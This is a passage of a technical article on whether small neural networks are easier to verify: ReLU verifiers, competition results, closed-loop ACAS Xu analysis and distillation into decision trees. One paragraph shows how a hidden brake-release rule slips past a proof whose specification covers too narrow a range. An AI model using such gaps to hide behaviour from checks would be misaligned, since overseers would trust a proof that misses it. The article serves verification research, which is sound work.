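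TRM uses the same design. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 6,829,058 parameters in TRM's network and 448,719,872 in the table. TRM is usually described as a model with 7 million parameters, but that figure leaves out the table, which holds more than 98 percent of the total.

The table is essential to the result. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or random identification number, its accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero. They suggest that each entry in the table may act as a small program for one puzzle, which the network carries out, but they haven't tested this on the model's internal values. If they are right, an audit of the network alone would miss the programs it runs.

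Most of the table turned out to be unnecessary, although it looks like a clear case of complexity moving into the inputs. It has about 876,000 entries because training uses many rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of each puzzle, and every version has its own entry. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) replaced the entries with separate descriptions of the puzzle, its orientation and its colours, and a small network that combines them. They compared the original table with this replacement in a recursive model that has about 14 million parameters, not counting the table.

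| Table | Parameters in the table | Solved within 2 attempts | Solved within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 448.9 million | 78.5% | 91.4% |
| Structured | 1.5 million | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Structured, with a small entry for each version | 29.6 million | 80.7% | 90.6% |

With two attempts, the structured table did about as well as the full table, which is 300 times its size. Shrinking the table may still reduce performance a little, because the full table did slightly better with 1,000 attempts. In another experiment, on the benchmark's training tasks, the full table also solved 19 puzzles that none of the purely structured versions could.

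All three models in the comparison also learned from extra examples generated by programs that follow each training task's rule. These examples had raised the full table's score from 60 to 78.5 percent. The full table had them too, so they don't explain why the structured table could be so small. But part of the model's ability came from these outside programs, and its parameter count doesn't measure that either.

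### When the task is simple

The smaller table worked because the task was simpler than the original table suggested. A rotated puzzle has the same rule as the original, so the model doesn't need to store the rule again. Any system that does a task has to contain enough information to describe the task, whether in its weights, tables or code. Most networks start with far more than this minimum, and engineers can remove the excess without moving it elsewhere. Complexity has to move only when a model becomes too small for the task.

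Simple tasks can also keep behaviour simple over time. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's answers to mazes largely stabilised after the first update, probably because the whole maze is visible at the start. The Alignment Research Center completely explained a network with 10 parameters that only has to compare two numbers in two steps, so no behaviour was left hidden in a longer process or a prepared input.

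Controllers copied from the worm's touch reflex needed more input processing when the task grew. In Hasani, Lechner and colleagues' 2018 experiments, a circuit with 11 neurons and 28 connections learned to balance a pendulum on a cart. Its inputs were the pendulum's angle and the cart's position, which have obvious meanings and need no other network to prepare them. The researchers then used the same circuit to control a simulated running robot with 17 inputs. The circuit could not take that many, so they added a layer that combines them into two numbers. That layer needs at least 34 weights, which is more than the number of connections in the circuit.

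## Is a smaller network easier to prove safe?

Smaller networks are often easier to verify, but the difficulty depends mainly on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the range of inputs being checked. That number can differ greatly between networks of the same size and between properties of the same network. A proof doesn't require anyone to follow the network's computation, so the measure of size that matters to a human reader may not matter to a verifier, the program that searches for the proof.

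### How a verifier works

As *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, a network without its activation functions is plain linear arithmetic, which standard software handles easily. The ReLUs are what divide the problem into separate cases. Many verifiers handle these cases with a method called branch and bound:

1. Write the network as equations and add the opposite of the property. An input that satisfies all of this is a counterexample. If no such input exists, the property holds.
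2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound for the sum inside each ReLU. If the sum can never be negative, the ReLU is always on. If it can never be positive, the ReLU is always off. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided.
3. Use these bounds to limit the output. If the limits rule out a violation, stop.
4. If they don't, pick an undecided ReLU and split the problem into one case where it is on and another where it is off. Return to step 2 for each case.

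The brake controller needs one split. Suppose we want to prove that the brake value never exceeds 1 when the closing speed v is between 5 and 10 and the gap g is between 0 and 10. The sum in ReLU A, 2v − g, lies between 0 and 20, so A is always on. The sum in B, 2v − g − 10, lies between −10 and 10, so B is undecided. The brake value is 0.1 × A − 0.1 × B, so the simplest upper bound combines the largest A with the smallest B, which gives 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 0 = 2.

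This bound is too loose to prove the property, because A cannot be 20 while B is 0. The verifier therefore splits on B:

- If B is on, the brake value is 0.1 × (2v − g) − 0.1 × (2v − g − 10), which is exactly 1.
- If B is off, 2v − g is at most 10, so the brake value is at most 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Neither case allows a value above 1, so the property holds. If the speed were between 9 and 10 and the gap between 0 and 5, the sum in B would lie between 3 and 10. Both ReLUs would always be on, so the verifier would not need to split.

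In a deeper network, splitting a ReLU into its active and inactive cases also narrows the bounds of later neurons, which can settle many of their states without further splits. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

### What the hardness result means

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but no known method finds one quickly for every network. In the worst case, known methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

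The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x or y or z is true". If true is 1 and false is 0, one ReLU can check this condition:

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Another neuron adds up the results, and the total equals the number of conditions only when all of them hold. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

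This result concerns the hardest possible networks, not the ones that training usually produces, and it does not set a size above which verification becomes impossible. Some verifiers can handle even networks built from logic puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which researchers run verifiers on the same problems. One set of problems had 100 puzzle networks with 100 to 35,000 parameters each. Four of the 13 verifiers solved them all, although others solved only about half.

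### Avoiding aircraft collisions

The 45 ACAS Xu networks show how far verifiers have come. Engineers trained the networks to replace a lookup table about 1,000 times their size. Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. For six of those properties, the table compares the team's solving times with those of Vibecheck, a verifier entered in the 2026 competition.

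| Property | Result | Time in 2017 | Time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Holds for all 45 networks | 2.7 hours per network on average, with 4 unsolved | 3 to 6 seconds per network |
| The advice is not "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | Holds for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested | 11 minutes per network on average | 2 to 6 seconds per network |
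| The advice is a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Holds for the network tested | 5.4 hours | 6 seconds |
| The advice is "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away | Holds for the network tested | 50 hours | 8 seconds |
| The advice is never a strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | Fails for the network tested | Unsolved | 2 seconds |
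| After a weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | Fails for the network tested | 11 hours | 1 second |

The 50-hour proof became about 20,000 times faster because of better methods and hardware. The networks are the same size as in 2017, so none of the speedup came from shrinking them. The 2026 competition included 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property, and three verifiers settled all of them, proving the property for 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

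Verifiers could do this because they needed to examine only a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10^90 activation patterns that 300 ReLUs allow. Katz and colleagues needed about 52,000 splits for 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, to prove that the networks do not give the all-clear when another aircraft is approaching head-on.

### The same networks with moving aircraft

These properties concern one piece of advice at a time. An aircraft receives new advice every second, and each turn changes the network's next input. A proof that the network always advises a turn in a dangerous position therefore doesn't show that the turns will prevent a collision.

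Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested this in a closed loop. They made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They then worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same height:

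1. Divide all the possible collisions into small groups with similar positions, speeds and headings.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and keep the ones where the advice would lead to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain or the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active.

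If a path reached the second of these end points, the rounded system allowed a collision. Bak and Tran then made the grid finer until they found cases where the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

This method only requires running the networks, so it works for networks of any size or design. The amount of computation depends on the number of grid positions, which can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Removing neurons would reduce the computation for each run but not the number of positions to check.

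### Fewer weights or fewer undecided ReLUs

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, studied what makes a network easier to verify. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, then tried to prove each one robust by showing, for each test image, that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make the network misread the digit. They started with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and added other techniques one at a time.

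| Training | Accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.2% | 19% | 2,970 seconds |
| Adding a penalty on the size of the weights | 99.0% | 82% | 22 seconds |
| Adding the deletion of weights below 0.001 | 99.0% | 89% | 12 seconds |
| Adding the removal of ReLUs that are nearly always on or nearly always off | 98.9% | 92% | 6.4 seconds |
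| Adding a penalty on undecided ReLUs | 98.7% | 94% | 0.5 seconds |

The penalty on the size of the weights made the largest difference, but the times in the first two rows are not strictly comparable. The time limit was an hour per image for the first network, which the verifier ran on only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others. Besides reducing the number of weights, the penalty made the remaining ones smaller, which narrows the range of a neuron's sum and may have settled some ReLUs. Deleting the tiny weights roughly halved the solving time, and this step comes closer to isolating the effect of fewer weights because such weights barely change the bounds.

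The penalty on undecided ReLUs had a much clearer effect. If u and l are the upper and lower bounds of a ReLU's sum, the penalty is:

−tanh(1 + u × l)

Tanh turns large positive numbers into values near 1 and large negative numbers into values near −1. In the brake controller, the bounds −10 and 10 would give ReLU B a penalty of almost 1, while the bounds 3 and 10 would give it a penalty of almost −1. Training therefore pushes the network towards ReLUs that stay either on or off when the input changes slightly.

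Xiao and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in the strength of this penalty. The network with the stronger penalty had 16 percent as many undecided ReLUs and was 65 times faster to verify, but it was 1 percentage point less accurate. They suggest that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them undecided, would probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all undecided.

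Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate and perhaps less robust. On small photographs, with changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7 to 20 percent. But accuracy fell from 51 to 40 percent, and the share of images that the network still classified correctly under a strong attack fell from 31 to 27 percent.

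A test described by Ladner and colleagues suggests that shrinking the whole network can also help. It compared ordinary and wider versions of an image classifier, both trained to be provably robust. The verifier checked each version on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Proved robust, ordinary | Proved robust, wide | Ran out of time, ordinary | Ran out of time, wide |
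|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.0% | 60.3% | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.5% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.8% | 28.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% |

The narrower network left fewer images undecided in two of the three comparisons, although it was slightly less accurate in all three. In the first, it also had clearly more proofs.

Difficulty can even change when the network's behaviour does not. The ReluSplitter benchmark in the same competition uses a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. For example, suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 2 and 6, so its ReLU is always on. The following expression also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are undecided:

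ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z) + 4

Two verifiers still solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, while the verifier that came third overall solved 78 percent.

Networks can also shrink by using less memory for each weight. A binarised network restricts its weights to −1 and 1, so each takes one bit instead of the usual 32. The competition included three binarised networks that recognise traffic signs, with 45 robustness properties to verify. No verifier proved any of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 36 and left 9 unsettled. Since at least 36 of the properties were false, the result is better evidence of how fragile these networks are than of whether verifiers can handle binarised networks.

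### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, 13 verifiers competed on 30 sets, which contained 553 networks and 3,618 problems.

Many of the problems ask whether small changes to an image can change its classification. Others ask whether:

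- the error of a network that looks up database records stays within a limit
- a network's plan for a power grid respects the limits of the power lines
- an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life changes in the right direction when its inputs change
- a controller keeps a system stable.

The table gives the winner's results on five of the sets.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
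|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying images with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs with binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images with VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

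The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty here. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. The drone controller was the smallest network in the table, but only two verifiers proved any of its properties. With about half a minute for each problem, the third-place verifier found 8 of the 12 counterexamples and proved nothing.

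These comparisons are not controlled. Some of the VGG-16 properties change only one pixel, which probably leaves most ReLUs settled. The transformer set excludes images that a simple method could verify, so it contains only harder cases. Transformers also multiply internal values together, which creates difficulties besides the ReLUs. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The transformer set is a poor test for such errors because its designers also removed images for which they found counterexamples.

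### Networks that run over time

A verifier can handle a recurrent network by copying it once for each time step and treating the copies as layers. The 16-neuron network that the Alignment Research Center could not fully explain then has 160 ReLUs for a list of ten numbers. The 19-neuron driving controller uses S-shaped functions instead of ReLUs, so a verifier would also have to bound curves that it cannot split into two straight pieces.

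Another approach is reachability analysis, which calculates the set of all values a system could reach from a given set of starting values. It repeats this for each time step and checks whether the set ever includes an unsafe value. Calculating the exact set is often too slow, so verifiers use a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain it.

The choice of shape matters because errors build up over time. Take a network with one stored value x, which changes at each step as follows:

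new x = x − 0.5 × ReLU(x)

If x starts between 0 and 1 and each step replaces it with x − 0.5·ReLU(x), each step halves it, so after ten steps it is between 0 and about 0.001. A verifier that stores only a lower and an upper bound, and treats x and ReLU(x) as unrelated, calculates a much wider range. After one step, its range runs from 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 to 1 − 0 = 1. The lower bound falls by another 0.5 at each step, so after ten steps the range is −5 to 1, six times as wide as at the start.

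Better shapes, such as zonotopes and star sets, keep track of how values depend on one another and can avoid this error. Ladner and colleagues describe two verifiers that use them. NNV can analyse recurrent networks and networks defined by differential equations, while CORA can analyse a controller together with the machine it controls, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance.

A proof about a single step can cover any number of steps, without following the system through each one. If every state in a safe region leads to a state in that region, a system that starts there never leaves it. The tent map's output stays between 0 and 1 for the same reason.

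One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses this approach for control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and include the controller, the system's dynamics and a learned function that marks out the safe region. Three verifiers solved all 12 problems, proving 6 and finding counterexamples for the other 6. The drone problems also use a learned function, which is meant to show that the drone settles into a stable state. But another small network simulates the drone's movements, so the proofs apply to the simulation and not directly to a real drone.

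### What a proof covers

A verifier can prove properties of a network that is too large for a person to understand by reading its parameters. The competition's winner did this for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, far more than the ACAS Xu networks. Understanding how a network works can shorten the proof, as it did for the small transformers that find the largest number in a list.

A verifier could also find a hidden rule without anyone reading the weights. Suppose someone adds the unit that releases the brake at speeds above 40. If the specification requires full braking at all speeds from 10 to 50 when the gap in metres is no larger than the speed, the verifier will find a counterexample, such as a speed of 41 and a gap of 20. But if the specification covers only speeds up to 40, the proof will succeed despite the hidden rule.

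A specification can also be stricter than anyone intended. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples for 35 networks, but later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

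Specifications are harder to write when the inputs are images or text, because nobody has a formula for "every image of a runway" or "every way of asking this question". To verify a network that steers an aircraft on the ground by camera, researchers joined it to a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other changes in the scene. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and nine verifiers settled all 60 of its properties. The proofs cover every image the second network can generate from the stated inputs, but a real camera may produce others.

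A set of language problems has a similar gap. It uses two networks of about 4,000 parameters each, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Its inputs are 30 numbers that a language model calculates from the user's sentence. To write a specification, the researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting numbers. A verifier had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The winning verifier proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples for the other 662. However, a counterexample may not match any real sentence, and a new wording may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that calculates the 30 numbers.

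Even when the specification is correct, the proof depends on the software that produces it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a result very close to a limit can change depending on the software that runs the network. Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 problems, the organisers counted one of the winner's answers and 94 of the fourth-place verifier's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

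## Does turning a network into a decision tree make it checkable?

A decision tree is usually easier to check than a neural network because its cases are already written out. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is a list of conditions followed by an answer. For a network, a verifier has to work out the cases by splitting ReLUs into active and inactive states. Researchers therefore train trees to imitate networks and then verify the trees. But a proof about a tree applies to the original network only if the two always give the same output. If they don't, the proof is useful for safety only if engineers deploy the tree instead of the network.

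### How VIPER builds a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER. It copies a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state of a game or control task. The original policy is usually a network that learned the task by trial and error. VIPER works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
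2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the examples, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
5. Fit a decision tree to the training set and return to step 1.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Step 1 uses the tree's own runs because a small mistake can lead the tree to states the network never reaches. If the training set contained only the network's runs, the tree would have no examples of how to recover.

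The weight of a state s in step 4 is:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after action a in state s if the network makes all the later choices. V(s) is the expected total reward if the network also chooses the action in s. The weight is the gap in expected reward between the network's choice and the worst available action. If a ball is far from the paddle and the three possible moves have expected rewards of 20, 20 and 19, the weight is 1. If the ball is about to land and the rewards are 20, 5 and 0, the weight is 20, so VIPER picks this state 20 times as often as the first.

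Bastani and colleagues use an invented corridor to show that the copy that agrees with a network most often may not perform best. The network walks left and turns off at one spot to collect the largest prize. A copy that always walks left agrees everywhere except at that spot, but misses the prize and scores nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, yet reaches another prize worth nearly as much.

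### A proof for a simple game

The clearest success was on a simplified version of the video game Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high, and a paddle 8 units long must keep it from leaving through the bottom. VIPER turned a policy network with 600 neurons into a tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves). Both played perfectly in trial games.

Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. In each case, the tree's action and the ball's movement follow linear rules, so the researchers could write 40 steps of play as linear conditions and use Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for a starting state from which the ball doesn't return in time.

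Z3 found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that situation or by lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

This proof covers the whole closed loop of paddle and ball, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. But it depends on an exact model of the game, with no friction and a minimum vertical speed for the ball. The original network did not lose from the position that Z3 found, so copying the network into a tree introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other losing positions.

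### Weaker proofs for harder tasks

The tree for the original Atari version of Pong had 769 nodes and got a perfect score of 21, but the researchers could not prove that it wins because they had no equations for how the game works. The network it copied used images of the screen. The tree used seven numbers that researchers had chosen, such as the ball's position and speed, so it did not have to find the ball in the image.

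For this tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the seven numbers could vary without changing the chosen move. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. They also trained a network on the same seven inputs and checked it with Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues had used on ACAS Xu. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out on the fifth after an hour. The speed advantage of trees may be smaller now, because verifiers for networks have become thousands of times faster on some problems.

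In the cart-pole task, a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A decision tree with one test and two leaves got a perfect score. The solver Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays close to upright for the first ten steps. The researchers had wanted a proof for unlimited time, and they had to replace the physics with a linear approximation to get this one.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, which means that the cart and pole settle at a target position. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, although the tree had a perfect score. They then used VIPER to copy a controller calculated from the equations of motion by a standard method. They proved that this tree is stable if all four state variables start within 0.03 of the target, again using an approximation of the physics. The proof shows that a small tree can be easy to verify, but this tree was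 not copied from a neural network.

### Size against performance

Trees grow quickly as the task gets harder or the required score rises. The table shows the smallest trees that reached each of three scores in Atari Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. VIPER extends DAgger, an older method that also collects states over several rounds but does not weight them.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
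|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Weighting the states made the trees much smaller, but gaining the last point still took six times as many nodes. VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot, and the tree's reward was about 4 percent lower than the network's.

A person can follow a single move in the 769-node tree because it takes at most 16 comparisons, but understanding the whole policy means keeping track of 384 tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that deep VIPER trees fail Lipton's standard of simulatability because people cannot do the computation themselves.

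Some of this size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils policy networks into trees and then prunes the trees in stages, so a reader can see how each complex tree becomes simpler. Other researchers learn policies as short programs without copying a network, but they need carefully designed building blocks or a language model to help explain the result.

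### Soft decision trees

In an ordinary tree, each test leads to one branch or the other. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used tests that give a probability for each branch. If x is the list of inputs, a test has its own list of weights w and a bias b, and the probability of taking the right-hand branch is:

p = σ(x · w + b)

The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. A small change in a weight changes the probabilities only slightly, so Frosst and Hinton could train the whole tree at once, like a neural network. They trained it on a mixture of the correct labels and a network's predictions.

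| Task | Tree trained on labels alone | Tree trained with a network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Capital letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

For the letters, the last column is for a combined group of networks. Distillation improved both trees, but the distilled digit tree still made about four times as many errors as the network, and the distilled letter tree made nearly five times as many as the group.

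The tests in these trees can be easy to interpret when shown as pictures. One test in a smaller digit tree only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its largest weights were in the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree trained on the board game Connect 4, the first test separated games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

Each digit image has 784 pixels, so the eight tests on one route through the tree still take 6,272 multiplications. At five seconds each, a person would need nearly nine hours. This estimate assumes that the tree uses only its most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves made the trees slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include every test in the tree.

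### Converting a network exactly

A ReLU network can also be converted into a tree that gives exactly the same output for every input. The brake controller takes two tests:

1. Is 2v − g greater than 0? If not, the brake is 0.
2. Is 2v − g greater than 10? If so, the brake is 1. If not, it is 0.1 × (2v − g).

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network without feedback connections has an equivalent decision tree. Each test in the tree determines whether one ReLU is on, and each leaf contains the linear function for one activation pattern. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies the idea to controllers. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) turns the tree into a program, so engineers can train a small network in the usual way and get a policy written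 as if-then rules.

The difficulty is that the tree can become very large. In a deeper network, the sum inside a neuron depends on which earlier ReLUs are on, so the tree needs a separate version of that neuron's test for each combination. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a layer of two ReLUs followed by a layer of three. The first neuron in the second layer needs up to four versions of its test, and the whole tree can have 32 leaves. A tree built from a network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ leaves.

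Monke and colleagues designed their algorithm to save time and memory, but they acknowledge that it may still have trouble scaling to more complex networks and data, such as images. An exact tree for an ACAS Xu network would have about 20 billion leaves by Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb. Katz and colleagues proved one property with about 1,240 splits per network, so writing out the whole tree can be far more work than verifying the network directly.

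*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that a network with M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because different branches share the same parameters. A network can therefore be a compressed form of a tree, and converting it to a tree removes the compression without making the function simpler.

Even a small exact tree can be hard to read, because each test may combine all the inputs. Monke and colleagues therefore use the linear functions in the leaves to calculate how much each input matters. In the middle case of the brake controller, for instance, increasing the speed by one metre per second has twice the effect of shortening the gap by one metre. In test cases with a known correct explanation, their method matched it, while popular methods such as LIME and SHAP did not.

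Conversion could be easier for a network that already works like a small decision tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that finds such a tree in a reasonable time by examining the network's internal values. The algorithm assumes that these values encode each partial route through the tree in a simple linear form, and an auditor would have to confirm this for each network.

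### Which questions are easier to answer about a tree

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. Every model in the analysis takes yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the problems not marked "fast", no known method is fast on every case.

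| Question | Decision tree | Single linear unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the answer? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees the answer? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of choosing the rest give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

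coNP-complete problems are NP-complete problems with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

Trees do well on the first question because a computer can go through the leaves with a different answer and count how many inputs would have to change to reach each one. The probability of a "yes" is also simple to calculate. If all combinations of yes-or-no inputs are equally likely, a leaf behind three different tests covers one eighth of them, so adding up the shares of the "yes" leaves gives the exact probability. The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate this kind of estimate for neural networks.

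But "fast" is relative to the size of the tree. If converting a network produces a tree with billions of leaves, a method that checks each leaf once may still take too long. If every network had a small equivalent tree that was quick to find, the hard questions about networks would become easy too, which few researchers expect. The trees that Barceló and colleagues studied also test one input at a time, so their results do not automatically apply to exact conversions, whose tests combine several inputs.

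The same analysis somewhat supports the idea that shallower networks are easier to explain. If an unproven assumption about the difficulty of certain problems holds, the question about changing k inputs is harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones. All these results concern the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people find understandable. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall behaviour.

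### Unnecessary conditions in a tree's explanations

The usual explanation of a tree's decision is the list of conditions along its route. This list is always accurate, but it can contain conditions that do not matter. For example, a tree might brake if either of two sensors detects an obstacle. It tests sensor 1 first, and tests sensor 2 only if sensor 1 detects nothing. When only sensor 2 detects an obstacle, the list is "sensor 1 detects nothing and sensor 2 detects an obstacle". The second condition is enough to cause braking, but a reader might conclude that both are needed.

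In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) proved that the number of unneeded inputs tested along a route through a tree can grow without limit. Their example is a rule that gives "yes" if inputs 1 and 2 are both on, or inputs 3 and 4 are both on, and so on through all the pairs. A tree for this rule can have a route that tests every input, even though one pair is enough to guarantee the answer. The tree still needs every test, because each one affects the answer for some other combination of input values.

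The problem is common in practice. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) examined trees that two learning programs built from a range of public datasets. On average, 32 percent of the routes in one program's trees contained unnecessary conditions, compared with 47 percent in the other's. In a deep tree for diagnosing thyroid disease, one route had 40 conditions, but 5 or 6 input features were enough to guarantee the answer. Part of the excess came from testing the same feature several times. Unnecessary conditions also appeared in textbook examples and in trees that other researchers had optimised to be as small as possible.

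A computer can fix this by removing conditions one at a time as long as the rest still guarantee the answer, which took at most a few seconds per tree. None of the remaining conditions can be dropped, although a different set of conditions might be shorter. Finding the shortest explanation is the only problem in Barceló and colleagues' table that is hard for trees.

### Trees for a group of drones

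Work such as *MAVIPER* (2022) has extended VIPER to several agents that act together. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) tried to verify groups of five to seven simulated drones that send one another messages. The researchers used 100,000 examples to train a tree to copy each drone's network. On new examples, the trees chose the same action as the networks 78.2 percent of the time when given the 14 raw inputs, and 97.9 percent when the researchers replaced those inputs with 50 features they had designed.

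Each tree had about 1,800 tests, so a person could follow one decision but not the whole policy. Agreement was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for drones that chose from a fixed list of messages than for drones whose messages could take any value.

Farooq and Iqbal then used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system with random behaviour. The drones met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3 percent, below the limit of 1 percent.

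This is weaker than the proof for toy Pong. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of drones, so Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs and represented the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. The result therefore depends on those statistics, even for the trees. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in the statistics could add up to 1.68 percentage points for seven drones in the worst case. They say the total is still well below the limit, but 1.68 points alone would exceed it.

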